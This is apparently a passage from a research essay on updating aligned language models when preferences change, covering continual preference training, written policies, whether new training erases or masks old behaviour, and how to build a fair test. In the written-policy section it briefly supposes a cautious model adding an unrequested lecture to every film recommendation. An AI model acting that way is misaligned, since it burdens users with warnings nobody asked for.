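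The training rule is better suited to reversals than the objective is. CPPO, a version of PPO, adjusts the weights of its loss terms according to each response's probability and reward. For a response with high probability and low reward, it strengthens the learning term and weakens the term that preserves old behaviour. An outdated answer would fit this description if the current reward model gave it a low score. But the researchers also trained the reward model to retain its earlier judgements, which could keep that score high.

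The researchers tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about other topics, without access to the first set during the second stage. CPPO's final score from a separate reward model was 3.21, compared with 2.61 for PPO and 2.67 for retraining with PPO on both sets. The researchers blame PPO's instability for the lower score from retraining, which one would expect to do best. The language model was a small GPT-2, so I wouldn't assume that the advantage carries over to current models. *COPR* (2024) takes a similar approach, fitting new preferences under constraints that preserve the old ones.

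*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tasks in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The method keeps a sample of the earlier data and mixes it with each new set. After the last task, the model's average score on the earlier tasks was 0.9 points higher than when it had first learned them, whereas with CPPO it was 8.4 points lower. LifeAlign's final average was 37.7, close to the 38.0 from training on all six tasks at once.

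Two of LifeAlign's safeguards would probably hinder an update if people reversed a judgement. The first is a loss that multiplies the DPO loss by $(1-\sigma(m))^2$. This factor is 0.96 when the margin $m$ is −4 and 0.0003 when it is 4, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Once the model has learned a new judgement, old pairs in the stored sample that contradict it would count as wrongly ranked, and training would push hard to restore the old judgement. The second safeguard halves the part of each update that lies along the directions of earlier updates. This would weaken the reversal, because undoing an earlier update means moving back along its direction. A developer would first have to remove the outdated pairs from the sample, and tracing could help to find them.

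How much a model forgets without such safeguards varies widely. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one objective and then on another. The table shows the percentage of test pairs for the first objective on which the model favoured the preferred response more strongly than it did before either round of training. A value of 50 means no overall effect.

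| Data | First objective | Second objective | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| Anthropic | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose | Coherent | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent | Verbose | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 |
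| UltraFeedback | Follows instructions | Honest | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honest | Follows instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 |

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes substantially less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at a similar level of success on the new task, mainly because it trains the model on responses it has just written. This makes reinforcement learning useful when a preference changes but the model's other behaviour should stay the same.

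### Editing a written policy

A developer can also state the new norm in words. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model checks responses against a written list of principles, and the results guide the labels for preference training. To update the model, the developer edits the list, generates new labels and repeats the training. Other methods apply the principles while the model is answering. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite several, including one from 2025 that uses principles to guide the choice of words. They see such methods as a complement to further training, because the model doesn't retain what the principles say.

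When a model lacks a norm, the natural remedy is a written policy. A policy such as "Ask before spending the user's money" takes one sentence, requires no old examples, and is easy to inspect and withdraw.

Vague norms are harder to write down. If the rule is to mention racist portrayals when recommending old films, the model must decide which films need a mention and how much to say, and a cautious model may add a lecture to every recommendation. With a run-time policy, the old behaviour also remains in the parameters and may return in a long conversation or wherever someone leaves the policy out. The model must also be able to apply the policy. When Son and colleagues added the time step to each training prompt, so that DPO could learn how preferences depended on the date, accuracy hardly improved. This is only weak evidence against written instructions, because a date gives much less information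 than a norm.

Editing a prompt takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible first thing to try. LANCET's main tests compared it only with training methods, so they don't show whether it works better than a good prompt.

### Do new data override old data or only cover them?

Zhang and colleagues justify LANCET partly by saying it is uncertain whether new data can "really" override the effects of outdated data. If new training only masks an old behaviour, the behaviour could return on topics the new data don't cover, or after further fine-tuning.

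The results on forgetting suggest that training on new data can considerably weaken what a model learned earlier. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs in the Anthropic data with opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, yet training for harmlessness removed 69 percent of the average margin the model had gained for helpfulness. In the LifeAlign experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on one task after another lowered scores on earlier tasks by 13 points. Researchers on continual training treat such losses as damage, but someone with outdated data wants the model to forget a chosen part of what it learned.

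There is also evidence that later training covers earlier learning rather than erasing it. Bhandari and colleagues compared the directions in which the two stages moved the model's LoRA adapter and found them almost exactly perpendicular in all eight cases, so the second stage did not retrace the first stage's path. It moved the adapter by only 5 to 16 percent of its length. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space of 84 million parameters, and training on switched labels might well have reversed the earlier movement. However, two other results also suggest covering: IF-Guide suppressed toxicity without removing it, and DPO failed to carry over to unseen prompts in LANCET's Safe RLHF tests.

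A low score for the old behaviour could mean that the update removed it or only hid it. A more informative test would be to train the updated model on a few examples of the old behaviour and count how many it takes to bring the behaviour back. If a model that never had the behaviour needs far more examples to learn it, then the new data had mostly hidden it, which may be good enough for many products.

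### What a developer needs to have

The choice of method often comes down to what the developer has kept or can collect. Influence functions are included here for comparison.

| Method | Dates of old judgements | New judgements | Old training data | Statement of the new norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by age (NS-DPO) | Yes | Yes, within the dataset | Yes | No |
| Selective forgetting (PEARL) | No | Yes, continuously | For the initial training | No |
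| Continual training (CPPO) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Continual training with replay (LifeAlign) | No | Yes | A sample | No |
| Written policy used in training | No | A model can generate them | No | Yes |
| Written policy read at run time | No | No | No | Yes |
| Influence functions | No | A small set, or examples of the outdated behaviour | Yes | Only to write replacement answers |

Influence functions look most useful when developers still have the old data but not reliable dates for it, and can collect only a small number of new judgements. If they can collect many, ordinary preference training becomes a strong alternative.

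### Data on preferences that really changed

None of the updating experiments described here used preferences that had changed over time. Son and colleagues' survey answers came from real people, but the "change" was a difference between countries. The PRISM ratings were also real, but the changes in them were simulated. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2025) still listed adapting to changing preferences as a topic for future research.

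*ProgressGym* (2024) comes closer to real change. It uses nine centuries of historical text and language models trained on different periods to test whether an alignment method can follow or predict changes in moral values. The text captures far larger shifts than any set of chatbot ratings. But what writers in a period thought worth publishing is different from a judgement between two responses, and the language and subjects changed along with the values.

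Long-running opinion surveys are another possible source. The World Values Survey has repeated some questions across rounds since the 1980s. A researcher could replace Son and colleagues' pairs of countries with two rounds from the same country. This would provide real dates and real changes, though still only for short answers to survey questions. Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiments did record repeated choices by the same people, but over two weeks at most.

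### Designing a fair test

A fair test of influence-based correction would start with preference pairs that similar groups of people judged at two dates several years apart. Each pair needs several judges at each date because judges sometimes give the opposite answer by chance. If 10 percent of preferences have really changed and a single judge gives the opposite answer by chance 10 percent of the time, the later judgements would differ from the earlier ones on 18 percent of the pairs, and half of those differences would be noise.

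The researchers would train a model on the earlier judgements and divide the later ones into two sets, one for correcting the model and one for grading it. Using the same pairs for both, as Min and colleagues did, makes any correction look better than it is. They would then compare several ways of spending the same budget:

- switching or deleting the old pairs that influence scores pick out
- doing the same to an equal number of random old pairs
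- doing the same to pairs that a current language model picks out
- discounting old pairs by date
- fine-tuning directly on the new judgements

Comparing the influence method with direct fine-tuning at equal compute has to include the compute used for tracing. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC run on 25,000 documents used about 16 processor-hours, so direct fine-tuning should run for an extra 16 processor-hours and use the same new judgements that the influence method uses as its query. Retraining a model on later judgements of all the training pairs would show how much improvement was possible.

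The grading set would need to be large. Even with 800 pairs on which opinion had really changed, a five-percentage-point difference between two methods would be only about two standard errors. If one preference in ten has changed, people would have to judge 8,000 pairs at both dates to find those 800. Each method would also need several training runs.

The other 7,200 pairs would show whether a correction had damaged preferences that people still hold. An average can hide this damage, because a few very large gains can outweigh many small losses. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a helpful model for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, its average margin for helpfulness doubled, but the share of pairs on which it had improved over the original model fell by ten points. The researchers should therefore report how many unchanged judgements each method reversed, and read the model's answers as well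 as compare its scores.
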